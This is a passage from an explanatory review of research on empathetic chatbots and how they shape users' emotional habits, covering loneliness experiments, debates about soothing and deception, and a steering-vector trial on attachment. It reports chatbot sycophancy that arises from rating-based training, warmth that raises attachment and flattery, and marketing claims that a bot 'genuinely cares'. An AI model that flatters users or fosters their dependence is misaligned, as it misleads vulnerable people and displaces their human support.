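# How empathetic chatbots affect users' emotional habits over time, and how to analyse the risks

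## What is an empathetic chatbot, and what is an emotional habit?

An empathetic chatbot is a program that converses with people, picks up signs of emotion in what they write or say, and responds with words of understanding. Some are companion apps built for friendship or romance, such as Replika and Character.AI. Others are general-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People use these for tasks like coding and homework, and many also talk to them about a bad day at work or a quarrel at home. One such conversation may lift a person's mood for an evening. Researchers have more recently begun to study how months of them affect emotional habits, the settled ways a person calms down, confides and deals with other people.

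### Emulated empathy

Psychologists have never settled what empathy is. "Everybody comes up with a definition, but nobody agrees," Mark Davis says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*. In everyday speech, the word can mean understanding another person's point of view, sharing their emotion, showing concern, or just listening well. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) describes a similar lack of agreement about machines. Companies advertise empathetic products (one sells customer-service software with "human empathy in every interaction") and critics answer that this is not real empathy, but the two sides have no shared definition.

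The narrower term "emulated empathy" means that a system detects a person's feelings and responds to them appropriately, whether or not it feels anything. The engineers' association IEEE used the term in a 2024 standard for systems that identify, measure, respond to or simulate emotional states. IEEE (2026) has since added recommendations for general-purpose AI sold as a companion, assistant or partner.

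Andrew McStay, who chaired the group behind the newer standard, distinguishes weak from strong empathy in an interview for IEEE. In his example of strong empathy, someone is lost in a building just before a meeting, and a passer-by who has felt the same mild panic recognises it and feels moved to help. Weak empathy is the ability to observe someone, judge their state and respond suitably, which a machine can do without having experienced that state itself. McStay and Bakir include solidarity and moral responsibility in strong empathy, which they hold AI fundamentally lacks. They set aside the argument that a brain and a computer might be functionally equivalent, so their claim will not persuade anyone who accepts that argument.

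Weak empathy is useful for tasks such as giving directions to a meeting room, which a machine can do as well as a person, but McStay worries that people will mistake it for strong empathy. The Emotional AI Lab's *The first ethical standard for AI companions* summarises the 2026 standard's position: AI "performs care, it doesn't feel it". Yet in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center of 1,000 American adults who use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes, 36% agreed that AI cares about their well-being.

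### How a chatbot comes to sound empathetic

Today's chatbots run on a language model, a program that takes in text and calculates how likely each word, or piece of a word, is to come next. It builds a reply by picking one, adding it to the text and calculating again.

Developers first train the model on a very large amount of human writing. The training procedure compares the model's prediction of the next word with the word the human author wrote, then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that word more probable. Novels, letters, advice columns and support forums contain many examples of people consoling one another. With enough of this material, the model learns that "I'm sorry, that sounds painful" is likely to follow "my brother and I aren't speaking", without a programmer having to write a rule for sympathy.

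But forums also contain scolding and jokes, so developers tune the model further on people's ratings. In a common method, raters compare two replies to the same message, and developers train a second program to predict which reply raters will prefer. They then train the chatbot to produce replies with high predicted scores. If raters favour warm and validating answers, the chatbot becomes warmer and more validating. This training can also produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with and flatter the user.

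The ratings typically cover brief, isolated exchanges, whereas people use the product for months, as Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 for relationship-seeking behaviour, which covers displays of personality, feeling, self-disclosure and personal interest in the user. Scores rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. Tuning on ratings may be part of the reason, though a company can also decide to make its product friendlier.

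A company can carry out that decision by placing written instructions, usually invisible to the user, before the conversation. These might tell the model to answer as a playful friend called Leo who never lectures. With different instructions, the same model can serve as a brisk office assistant or a devoted girlfriend. Users can add their own instructions too. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey, 28% had told their chatbot how to treat them and 16% had customised its personality.

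The last feature is memory, which a language model doesn't have by itself from one conversation to the next. The software around it stores earlier chats, or notes on them, and inserts the relevant parts into the text that the model receives. With a few added lines about a quarrel the user described on Monday, the chatbot can ask on Thursday how things are at home, and the question reads like a friend's concern.

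### From ELIZA to today's assistants

In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a simple pattern-matching program. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements back into questions, and Weizenbaum was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. In 2005 Timothy Bickmore and Rosalind Picard presented what they called relational agents, programs designed to build a lasting social and emotional bond with users. In their month-long experiment with 101 people, users of an exercise program liked and trusted its animated coach more when it had relationship-building skills than when it kept to the task. Replika brought the idea to a mass market from 2017, and its maker reported more than 40 million users in 2025, according to *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026). Mental-health chatbots mostly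 led people through structured exercises, according to *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026). General-purpose assistants, which reached the public with ChatGPT in 2022, had no such exercises and weren't designed for emotional support, but people confided in them anyway. The Reddit users whose posts Huang and colleagues analysed valued being able to talk at any time without being judged or owing anything in return. This use is often unplanned, and *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) describes emotional support as a by-product of conversations that began with some task. The uses of companion apps and general-purpose assistants now overlap. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), a study of heavy users with 202 survey responses and 30 interviews, found people using Replika as a writing assistant and ChatGPT as a confidant.

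### What counts as an emotional habit

Take a woman, Ruth, who quarrels with her partner every week or so. One night she types the whole story into a chatbot, reads a kind reply, calms down and sleeps. Her mood has changed. By morning the effect may be gone, and it gives no clue to what she will do after the next quarrel. Suppose, though, that she does the same after every quarrel for six months. Anyone who wants to know whether her emotional habits have changed can look at five things:

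- How she calms down or reinterprets the feeling. She used to go for a walk and reconsider what her partner had meant. She may now open the app before trying either.
- Whom she turns to. The call that once went to her sister may go to nobody.
- What she discloses, and whether there are matters that only the chatbot hears about.
- What she expects of others. A sister who is tired, busy or inclined to take the partner's side may begin to seem inadequate.
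- How she treats others: whether she listens, apologises and goes back to mend the quarrel.

Ruth is invented, but her situation is ordinary. One respondent to a survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center described talking to ChatGPT about arguments with a boyfriend over intimacy and added, "I never vent to my friends about this." In the same survey, 29% had talked to AI about problems in their personal relationships, and 39% had told it things they would not tell other people.

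Unlike a mood, a habit recurs when the situation recurs, and it can show even when the chatbot is absent. If the service fails for a week and Ruth rings her sister as she always did, the chatbot was a convenience, but if she cannot settle or no longer feels able to ring, her habits have changed. The change can also be good. For example, a chatbot might help her draft apologies often enough that she starts apologising without it.

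Emotional reliance means turning to a chatbot for emotional support and help managing feelings, and it is not harmful in itself. Emotional overreliance is reliance that has become compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's independence. Survey questions can roughly distinguish the two. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of people with suicidal thoughts and other mental health concerns, asked respondents whether AI supplements the support they get from people or substitutes for some of it. It also asked whether they need AI to cope with some emotional situations, whether they find it hard to cut down, and whether they carry on even when it interferes with sleep, work or relationships. Ruth could say that AI only supplements the support she gets from people, and answer no to the other questions.

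### How common emotional use is

Before their trial began, Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,028 British adults chosen to match the census. In the past year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Because habits need repetition, the weekly and daily figures are a better guide to how many people's habits could be changing. Younger people and heavy users of AI in general were the most likely to have sought such conversations. General-purpose assistants had been used by 68%, compared with 5% for AI designed for companionship. The 68% is probably a share of those who had sought emotional or social conversation, since only 33% of all the adults surveyed had used AI in this way.

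American estimates of emotional chatbot use depend heavily on what the survey counts. The Elon survey, for which the polling firm YouGov screened about 4,000 internet-using adults in May 2026, put "AI companion users" at 27%, but people could qualify through any of seven purposes, including amusement. According to the survey's detailed tables in *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026), 66% of this group had used AI for entertainment in the past six months, 38% for advice on personal matters, 32% to discuss their feelings and 20% when lonely. The 32% who had discussed their feelings amount to about 9% of internet-using adults. Other surveys give higher figures. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* cites a nationally representative survey in which around 25% of users had turned to AI for emotional support.

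Estimates vary even more for young people. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in which 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. For American teenagers, *AI Is Turning Too Human* (2026) cites one survey in which 12% used chatbots for emotional support or advice and another in which 72% had used an AI companion at least once. These results are consistent, since someone can try a companion app once without relying on it. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) cites a 2025 global survey in which 70.5% of respondents used AI for emotional support. That is so far above the British and American results that it is safer to treat it as an outlier.

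Emotional use appears much less common when measured as a share of conversations than as a share of people. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* cites survey results alongside Anthropic's estimate that 2.9% of conversations with Claude were emotional in nature. Someone who uses an assistant for work every day and for a private worry once a month counts as an emotional user in a survey, but very few of their logged conversations are emotional.

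### How researchers tell cause from coincidence

In the Gallup survey, young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier than those who did not. They may have turned to the chatbot because they were lonely, or the chatbot may have made them lonelier. Or something else, such as a move to a new town, may have caused both. This last possibility is an example of confounding, in which an outside factor influences both the behaviour and the outcome and makes them look causally linked. According to Gault, Gallup's researchers warned that they could not distinguish between such explanations using their data.

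A randomised trial deals with confounding by assigning treatments at random. If the groups are large enough, they start out alike on average in loneliness, age and all other traits, including unmeasured ones, so a later difference larger than chance would explain must come from the treatment. The group used for comparison is called the control group, and what a result means depends on what that group did. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned 2,028 adults to versions of one model that ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking, for conversations of five to ten minutes every weekday over four weeks. They also randomly assigned people to talk about personal and emotional topics or, as controls, about British policy debates. Because everyone talked to a chatbot, comparing these groups isolates the effect of warmth, or of emotional talk, but does not show how people would have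 fared without a chatbot. To answer that question in part, the researchers ran a second trial, in which 1,506 other people had a single conversation and returned a month later.

A panel study asks the same people the same questions at intervals, without intervening in their lives. Researchers might question Ruth and a few thousand others in January, April and July. If heavy users in January are lonelier by April than light users who were equally lonely at the start, the heavy use came before the difference in loneliness. Confounding is still possible, because an illness that began in December could have caused both the heavy use and the loneliness. But a panel study can follow ordinary use for a year or more.

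Two units recur in the results. A percentage point is the difference between two percentages, so a rise from 8% to 12% is four percentage points, but a 50% relative increase. Kirk and colleagues also use the term for points on rating scales from 0 to 100. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average. If scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average. Researchers express effects in standard deviations so they can compare questionnaires with different scales. For example, if loneliness scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 20, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations is two points, enough to move a person from the middle of the population past about four in every hundred others. Nobody would notice a change that small in Ruth, and a simple two-group trial would need nearly 1,600 people in each group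 for an 80% chance of detecting it.

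## What does an empathetic reply do for a person, and is relief always good?

A habit like Ruth's begins with single conversations that help. Since 2023, researchers have run many experiments on how one conversation, or even one reply, changes how a person feels. Most found at least a momentary benefit. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether such relief is always good for the person.

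### Fifteen minutes with a companion chatbot

The best-known experiments on loneliness come from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues), a 2024 working paper with a 2026 journal version. The journal version reports five studies, the first of which used only app-store reviews. Nearly 20% of Replika's reviews mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4% of ChatGPT's, and reviewers who mentioned it gave higher ratings. That is weak evidence of a benefit, since lonely people may like such apps more.

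For the second study, the researchers built a chatbot called Jessie on a version of GPT-3. They randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes chatting with it, chatting with another participant, watching YouTube or doing nothing. On a 100-point scale, loneliness fell by 6.8 points among those who talked to the chatbot and by 7.1 among those who talked to a person. It fell by 3.1 among those who watched YouTube, a change that could be due to chance, and rose by 4.9 among those who did nothing.

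The study concludes that the chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as human company did, but that comparison rests on groups of 54 and 46 people. The researchers had excluded about half of their 601 recruits, mostly for misreading a question about the survey, although the results held when those people were included. The human partner was also a stranger recruited online, who is a poor substitute for a sister or an old friend.

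In the third study, 314 people talked to an improved Jessie for 15 minutes a day for a week, while 362 others only reported how lonely they felt. Loneliness was about six points, or 0.2 standard deviations, lower after a session than before it. It also fell gradually over the week in the group without a chatbot, and the gap between the groups did not grow from day to day. Each session brought similar relief, with no sign that the effect accumulated. Only trials lasting weeks can show whether it eventually does, or whether the sessions start to harm the user.

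The fourth study compared three chatbots that ran on the same model with different instructions: Jessie; a formal assistant that offered no emotional response; and a bot limited to grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Among 1,381 participants, loneliness fell by 8.7 points with Jessie and 2.1 with the assistant, and barely changed with the limited bot. The researchers also measured "feeling heard", the sense that someone has understood you and received what you said with attention and respect. Scores averaged 71 out of 100 for Jessie, 25 for the assistant and 12 for the limited bot. In the statistical analysis, feeling heard explained more of the relief than how competently the chatbot conversed. But participants rated both after the chat, so some who already felt better may have given the chatbot credit for understanding them.

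Asking people about loneliness beforehand might itself affect the result, so in the last study the researchers asked 713 people only afterwards. Those who had talked to Jessie scored 11 points lower on loneliness than those who had used the limited bot. The journal version adds that neither self-disclosure nor distraction alone explains the benefit. According to Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), a business school's account of a seminar by De Freitas, chatting relieved loneliness more than journaling or watching YouTube did, and the loneliest people benefited most.

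### Feeling heard by a machine

Participants in most of those sessions knew they were talking to a chatbot. *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) tested how much that knowledge matters. People described a complicated situation in their own lives and received a reply from a person or from AI, with a label that might be true or false. The AI's replies made them feel more heard than human replies did, but an AI label made them feel less heard. According to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025), the two effects cancelled out when the labels were truthful, so people felt equally heard by AI and by a person.

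Later work gives rough estimates of these effects. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) cites a pooled analysis of 19 results in which people rated AI replies about half a standard deviation more empathic than human ones. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024) found that an AI label lowered perceived empathy by 0.27 standard deviations.

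The label effect has mostly held up. Rubin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy*, ran nine studies in which 6,282 people read AI replies labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. People rated the supposedly human replies as more empathic, mainly when the text stressed shared feeling and care. Even suspecting that the human had used AI lowered their ratings. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), by contrast, readers preferred AI-written relationship advice regardless of how it was labelled. However, 31% of them failed a check on whether they remembered the task, so many may have paid little attention to the label.

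The advantage of AI's wording seems to depend on who writes the human replies. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), a study of replies about verbal harassment, people felt 0.82 standard deviations more heard by AI than by human experts on reading the reply, and 1.15 more able to cope, though the figures don't show that anyone coped better later. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, found a much smaller gap when they used hand-picked human replies, some from crisis responders. AI then led by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.9 when undergraduate assistants had written the human replies.

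Wenger and colleagues also let participants choose whether a human or an AI would answer, with both labelled truthfully. In the first three studies, people chose the human 57%, 58% and 62% of the time, but rated the AI replies higher when they chose them. People can evidently want human company even if they think the AI's reply is better written.

### Which kind of help chatbots offer

There are several ways to help someone manage a feeling, and being heard is not always the one they need. Suppose Ruth describes the latest quarrel with her partner. A friend or a chatbot might answer in any of these ways:

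| Kind of help | What the helper does | A possible reply to Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Soothing | Lowers the distress directly | "It's over for tonight. Try to rest." |
| Validation | Treats the feeling as understandable | "Anyone would be hurt by that." |
| Reinterpretation | Suggests another way to see the event | "Could your partner have been worried about money?" |
| Problem solving | Works on the situation | "What do you want to say tomorrow?" |
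| Co-rumination, or shared brooding | Goes over the problem repeatedly without getting further | "That's the third time this month. What else has your partner done?" |

Validation can leave a feeling just as strong or make it stronger. Reinterpretation changes what Ruth believes about the quarrel, so it helps her only if the new belief is at least as accurate as the old one. Co-rumination can be pleasant, but it also has risks. The psychologist Amanda Rose, who introduced the term in 2002, found that children who co-ruminated had closer friendships but also more symptoms of depression and anxiety.

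To see what chatbots provide, Gueorguieva and colleagues sorted the content of replies to people seeking support on Reddit into ten tactics. In their first study, with three models, nearly every AI reply paraphrased the person's story, at least 90% validated the person's feelings and 88% or more gave advice. Human writers with a background in psychology paraphrased and advised about as often, but used a wider range of tactics. Newer models still paraphrased and validated almost every time but gave advice less often. GPT-4o gave it in 55% of replies.

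The order hardly varied either. In the first study, around nine in ten AI replies opened with paraphrase and validation before moving on to advice or information, compared with 61% of human replies. Reinterpretation mostly came later, mixed with encouragement. Only 1% to 11% of AI replies included questions, depending on the model. No AI reply described a personal experience, whereas 68% of replies from ordinary Reddit users did. Yin and colleagues also found that AI kept to emotional support and made fewer practical suggestions than people. So a chatbot's user can expect validation, but the amount of advice depends on the model and its instructions.

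None of this shows whether chatbots co-ruminate, because the researchers looked at single replies and brooding takes many. A chatbot that restates and validates each new complaint, without tiring or changing the subject, could plausibly keep someone brooding for hours, whereas a human friend would eventually stop to sleep.

### The case against soothing

Curry and Cercas Curry, in *Computer says "No"* (2023), object to the whole project of making chatbots respond empathetically. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

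1. Emotions carry information. Grief can show a person, and her family, how much she valued what she has lost.
2. Emotions also move people to act.
3. Painful emotions do both of these things. We call anger and guilt "negative" because they hurt, which doesn't make them mistaken.
4. Whether to calm or strengthen a feeling therefore depends on whether the person has good grounds for it, and on her character. A friend may stoke the anger of someone who never stands up for herself.
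5. A chatbot cannot judge this, because it doesn't understand the emotion, and nobody can hold it responsible when it gets things wrong.

If all this is right, a chatbot that soothes feelings merely because they hurt will sometimes take away a feeling that the person needed.

Curry and Cercas Curry give the example of a boss who refuses someone a deserved promotion because of her gender. In a hypothetical version, Nadia's manager tells her that clients "prefer dealing with a man" and promotes a less experienced colleague. That night she tells a chatbot that she is furious. Curry and Cercas Curry give four grounds for criticising an emotion, and none applies to Nadia's anger. It fits its target because she has suffered an injustice. She has good evidence for it, having heard the remark herself. Acting on it is prudent if she writes a complaint and doesn't shout at her manager in a meeting.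 And it isn't morally ugly, as delight at someone else's pain would be.

Suppose the chatbot suggests slow breathing and reminds Nadia that other opportunities will come, and she sleeps well. If she stays calm and lets the matter drop, she loses the promotion for good, and her manager can treat the next woman the same way. A reinterpretation, such as that the colleague probably had skills she hadn't noticed, could do more damage because it may talk her out of a true belief. The chatbot could instead acknowledge her anger, ask exactly what the manager said, and suggest that she write it down tonight and look up the complaints procedure in the morning. She might sleep just as well, she would still have her reason to complain, and being calmer might help her write a better letter of complaint.

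If instead the manager never made the remark and the colleague had the stronger record, validation would strengthen a mistaken grievance. The chatbot has only Nadia's account to go on, and sycophancy makes this error more likely.

The example supports the first four premises better than the fifth. A program can weigh the evidence in Nadia's story, or ask for more, without ever having been angry, and the paper includes no test showing that it must fail. Her friends also hear only one side, though they may know her and her manager. Curry and Cercas Curry rightly answer that what is permissible for a human may not be permissible for a machine, but this doesn't show that the machine does wrong. Nadia's case supports the milder conclusion in their abstract, where they ask designers to consider carefully whether and how to respond to emotions, but not the stronger one at the end of the paper, that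 emotional regulation "has no place in conversational AI".

### In defence of empathic AI

*In praise of empathic AI*, by Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, considers whether a machine's expressions of empathy benefit the people who receive them, leaving aside whether the machine can truly empathise. Paul Bloom is one of the co-authors, and Curry and Cercas Curry draw on his book *Against Empathy* for their own case.

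Human empathy has well-known faults. *In praise of empathic AI*, Inzlicht's later restatement for a business magazine, points out that people tire of giving empathy, avoid giving it to strangers and favour their own group. Inzlicht and his co-authors found that ChatGPT showed none of these tendencies when given prompts modelled on classic psychology experiments, but their tests were informal and the results are suggestive at best. People also tell a machine things that they would keep from a person who might judge them. Without a chatbot, someone awake at two in the morning with nobody to ring may get no sympathy at all.

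Inzlicht makes large concessions in this defence. He calls it dishonest and manipulative to offer people machine empathy without telling them what it is. He accepts that unconditional sympathy could excuse bad behaviour, such as exploiting a partner, and that people used to a tireless listener might come to resent their friends' limited patience. He and Cameron describe themselves as "cautious optimists" in *AI Alarmism Trades on Fear, Not Facts*. The experiments support their claim that people feel better after these exchanges, but this doesn't answer Curry and Cercas Curry, because in Nadia's case the relief itself leads to the harm.

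In *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023), the psychologist Anat Perry objects that sympathy matters partly because the person offering it gives something up. An AI gives up nothing to reply, so Perry argues that its reply cannot show that the recipient has any special importance. When Ruth's sister gives up sleep to stay on the phone with her, Ruth learns that she matters to her sister. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) builds on this idea with the claim that genuine empathy changes what we expect of a relationship, including how close it is and whether the other person will be there in future. A chatbot will also answer tomorrow, but it won't give Ruth practical help such as collecting her children from school.

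Wenger and colleagues provide a partial test. People saw more effort in AI replies than in human ones, by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale in the first study, which is evidence against the idea that they value human sympathy simply because it looks like more work. But perceived effort was more strongly associated with feeling heard for human replies than for AI ones, which gives Perry some support. Apparent effort is also different from sacrifice. A long, careful message from a machine may look effortful even to a reader who knows that nobody gave up time to write it.

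Perry and Inzlicht have since reviewed the evidence together, with Desmond Ong and Amit Goldenberg, in *AI-Generated Empathy* (2026). They agree that people rate AI's wording more highly, give lower ratings when they believe a reply comes from AI, and still tend to prefer human empathy even when they have to wait for it. The remaining dispute is mostly about long-term effects. For example, *Empathic AI Will Undermine Human Kindness* predicts that people will stop asking one another for empathy and stop giving it, a change in habits that ratings of a single reply cannot test.

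### Does emulated empathy deceive?

A chatbot that writes "I'm so sorry you're going through this" appears to report a feeling. *Is Deception in Emulated Empathy Innately Bad?* (Bakir and McStay, 2024) uses the philosopher John Danaher's term "superficial state deception" for a signal that a machine has an inner state it lacks. Some scholars call something deception only if someone intended to mislead. Others hold that anyone who comes to believe a robot cares about them has been deceived, whatever its maker intended.

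Bakir and McStay think such signals can be acceptable when they serve the user and the user knowingly plays along, as a theatre audience does. They object when a company uses the signals to hide its own interests or to suggest that the care is mutual, and they hold the company to a higher standard when users expect loyalty. They recommend that systems not feign mental states or report feelings in the first person, though they would weigh this against the pleasure people take in a lifelike partner. Their test is whether the pretence has real-world consequences or risks confusing anyone. This test works for a game but is harder to apply to emotional support, where the whole purpose is to have a real effect on the person.

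Relief doesn't seem to require mistaking the chatbot for a human. In the second study by De Freitas and colleagues, participants who knew Jessie was a chatbot became 6.8 points less lonely, compared with 9.9 points for the 32 who were told it was a person, believed it and stayed in the analysis. The groups were too small to show whether the difference is real. But someone can know that a chatbot is software and still believe that it cares, as many users in the Elon University survey did. Companies have encouraged this belief. Replika's maker, for example, promised on its app-store page that the chatbot would make users "feel HEARD, because it genuinely cares about you". A sympathetic phrase in conversation may pass as politeness, but the company made this factual claim in an advertisement without good grounds.

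Bakir and McStay also describe a less obvious deception, drawn from the philosopher Mlonyeni. An AI that learns to mirror its user's emotional attitudes can create an "emotional bubble", in which people think someone else shares their feelings when they are hearing their own repeated. Nadia might mistake the chatbot's indignation for a second opinion. Telling her it is an AI would not correct this, because she already knows that.

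### Which of these claims could evidence test?

Curry and Cercas Curry's worry about soothing would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could recruit people with a current grievance at work and randomly assign them to a chatbot that soothes, one that validates or one that helps them plan. A month later, they could ask who had raised the grievance and what happened. The experiments on loneliness and feeling heard measured how people felt but not what they did afterwards. Researchers could also test whether a chatbot can recognise justified anger by giving it one party's account of disputes in which both sides' evidence is on record. They could then compare its replies with the judgement of people who had read the evidence from both sides.

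To test Perry's premise, researchers would need to keep the words of a reply the same and vary what readers learn about the sacrifice behind it, for instance that the writer gave up a lunch break. They could then ask readers whether they would expect that person to help again, and observe whether readers offered any help in return. To test Inzlicht's concern that users may lose patience with friends, researchers would need to study repeated chatbot use over weeks and collect reports from both users and their friends.

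These trials would not settle all of the disagreement. A utilitarian would judge a comforting false belief by its results, while someone who thinks deception is wrong in itself would object even if the user slept better and never found out. Experiments also can't determine who should be held responsible when a chatbot calms a person who had good reason to be angry.

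## Can people come to want a chatbot more while enjoying it less?

The experiments on single conversations measured how much a reply pleased or comforted someone, but a habit like Ruth's also depends on what brings her back the next day. Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to have it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but a smoker may crave the twentieth cigarette of the day and hardly enjoy it.

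The distinction between wanting and liking comes from research on addiction. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) review their 1993 theory that certain dopamine systems in the brain produce wanting but not pleasure. Drugs can make these systems more sensitive for a long time in vulnerable people, who then want the drug more without liking it more. Wanting in this technical sense can be unconscious and need not feel pleasant, according to *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder*.

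Kirk and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute looked for a milder version of this pattern in chatbot users. In severe addiction, people pursue something despite serious harm. More often, heavy use displaces sleep, exercise or time with other people.

### Turning warmth up and down

The researchers needed versions of one chatbot that differed in little besides relationship-seeking behaviour. Written instructions would have been the simplest way to create them, but users can get a chatbot to depart from its instructions. In a simulation, users asked the chatbot halfway through a conversation to talk like a close friend or to act more like a tool. Versions controlled by instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, compared with less than a quarter of a point for versions controlled by a steering vector.

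A steering vector works on the model's internal calculations. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer represents the text as long lists of numbers. The vector is another list of the same length, which the software adds at one layer:

new numbers = original numbers + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ (lambda) controls how strongly the vector changes the original list. Suppose the lists had only three numbers, with (0.2, −1.0, 0.7) as the original and (0.4, 0.1, −0.2) as the vector. The layer would pass on (0.4, −0.95, 0.6) at λ = +0.5 and (−0.2, −1.1, 0.9) at λ = −1. The later layers then work from the altered numbers and produce different words.

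The researchers trained the vector on about 16,000 pairs of replies, each with one relationship-seeking reply and one relationship-avoiding reply. Training adjusted the vector until adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding replies more likely. It did not change the model itself, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B.

The trial used five doses: −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1. At 0, the model behaved as usual. At −1, it might respond to Ruth's description of her quarrel with a formal list of ways to reopen the discussion. At +1, it might joke with her, claim to have been through something similar and tell her how much it had looked forward to hearing from her.

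Steering doesn't always work this well. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found that its effects vary from one input to another and are unreliable for many behaviours. Kirk and colleagues therefore checked their vector on 297 people before the main trials. Perceived relationship-seeking rose steadily with steering strength (λ), while the coherence of the replies showed no clear trend. But scores on sycophancy tests also rose, from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = +1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trials used. Differences in how people responded to the warmer versions may therefore be partly due to flattery and agreement.

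### Four weeks of weekday conversations

Of the 2,028 British adults who entered the main trial, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 reached the last day. The researchers separately randomised the dose, the topic and the chatbot's memory. The emotional group chose from 25 personal topics, such as health, careers and relationships. The political group chose from 25 policy debates, in which the chatbot argued for the policy. The chatbot received summaries of earlier conversations for half the participants and started afresh each day for the other half.

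After every conversation, participants rated how likeable, engaging and helpful the chatbot was on scales from 0 to 100. On Fridays they also answered questions about attachment. The 1,506 people in the single-conversation trial came from the same recruitment pool. The researchers randomised dose, topic and memory within each trial, but didn't randomly assign people to trials.

Most of the results compare the two doses above zero (the warm versions) with the two below it (the cold versions). People rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging after the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging after the twentieth. Over the month, ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people finding the cold versions more engaging. People rated neither kind as more helpful.

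Emotional topics also made the chatbot 2.7 points more engaging than political topics in the first session, but gave no reliable advantage over the whole month. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the brief ratings used in training overestimate how much people will keep liking a warm chatbot.

### Sadder on Fridays

The main measure of wanting was a statement that participants rated each Friday: "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week." Agreement averaged six points higher with the warm versions than with the cold ones. It also rose by 1.9 points a week across the trial, and more steeply at higher doses.

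The warm versions raised people's sense of being understood by ten points on average, but that sense declined over the month while sadness at parting grew. Such sadness needn't be a bad sign, and the researchers acknowledge that excitement fades in good marriages too. But in good marriages, attachment usually deepens along with understanding.

People who had used a warm version also rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future. Emotional topics raised this intention by 7.5 points compared with political ones. Neither warmth nor topic had a detectable effect a month after a single conversation. People who felt sadder at parting had stronger intentions to seek AI companionship. Sadness was not randomised, so this could mean either that use creates further demand or that people already drawn to chatbots score higher on both.

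Because people can misreport their feelings, the researchers added a behavioural test. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so participants who said goodbye spent extra time unpaid. 44% chose to say goodbye, and their average sadness score was 66, compared with 36 among those who left.

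Some of the 44% who said goodbye after a month were probably just being polite. Their odds of saying goodbye were 0.79 (0.44/0.56), which is 2.02 times the odds after a single conversation, so about 28% must have said goodbye then. The 16-percentage-point increase is consistent with growing attachment, but people were not randomly assigned between the two trials.

The goodbye test also gives only limited support to the idea that warmth creates attachment. People said goodbye most often at a dose of +0.5, but many also did at −1, and the warm and cold versions did not differ reliably on average. At −1, 15.8% felt worse about the chatbot after their goodbye, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other doses, perhaps because some of them had hoped for a kinder farewell.

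### Why the warmest version was not the most attractive

A dose-response curve shows how an effect changes as the dose increases. In this trial, engagement, attachment, seeing the chatbot as a friend and wanting AI companionship in future all peaked at +0.5 and then fell, whereas the effects of many drugs keep rising or level off. The trial tested only five doses, so the true peak could lie anywhere between 0 and +1. Kirk and colleagues compare this pattern to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at a robot that looks almost human. A chatbot that claims to have lived through a divorce may likewise go further than people will accept from a machine.

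On the same scale, the typical model released in 2025 scored about +0.27, which is between the unsteered model and the most attractive dose. Making such an assistant slightly warmer might therefore increase attachment, but making it much warmer might put people off.

Giving the chatbot memory changed surprisingly few other results, although participants noticed it. They scored the chatbot 84 out of 100 for seeming to remember them when it had memory and 33 when it didn't. Warmth may partly create the same impression, since among participants whose chatbot had no memory, those with a warm version scored it 13 points higher on this measure than the others did.

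Warmth had one of its largest effects on whether people saw the chatbot as a tool or a friend. It moved their ratings 14 points towards friend, although the average stayed on the tool side. The shift appeared within a week and then held steady. After a month with a warm version, people's belief that AI really is conscious also rose by about five points, but a single conversation had no such effect.

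### What happened to wellbeing

Participants felt 2.5 points better straight after talking to a warm version than after talking to a cold one, but this benefit shrank over the weeks. The researchers also gave participants standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social contact before and after the month, and combined the answers into an emotional health score and a social health score.

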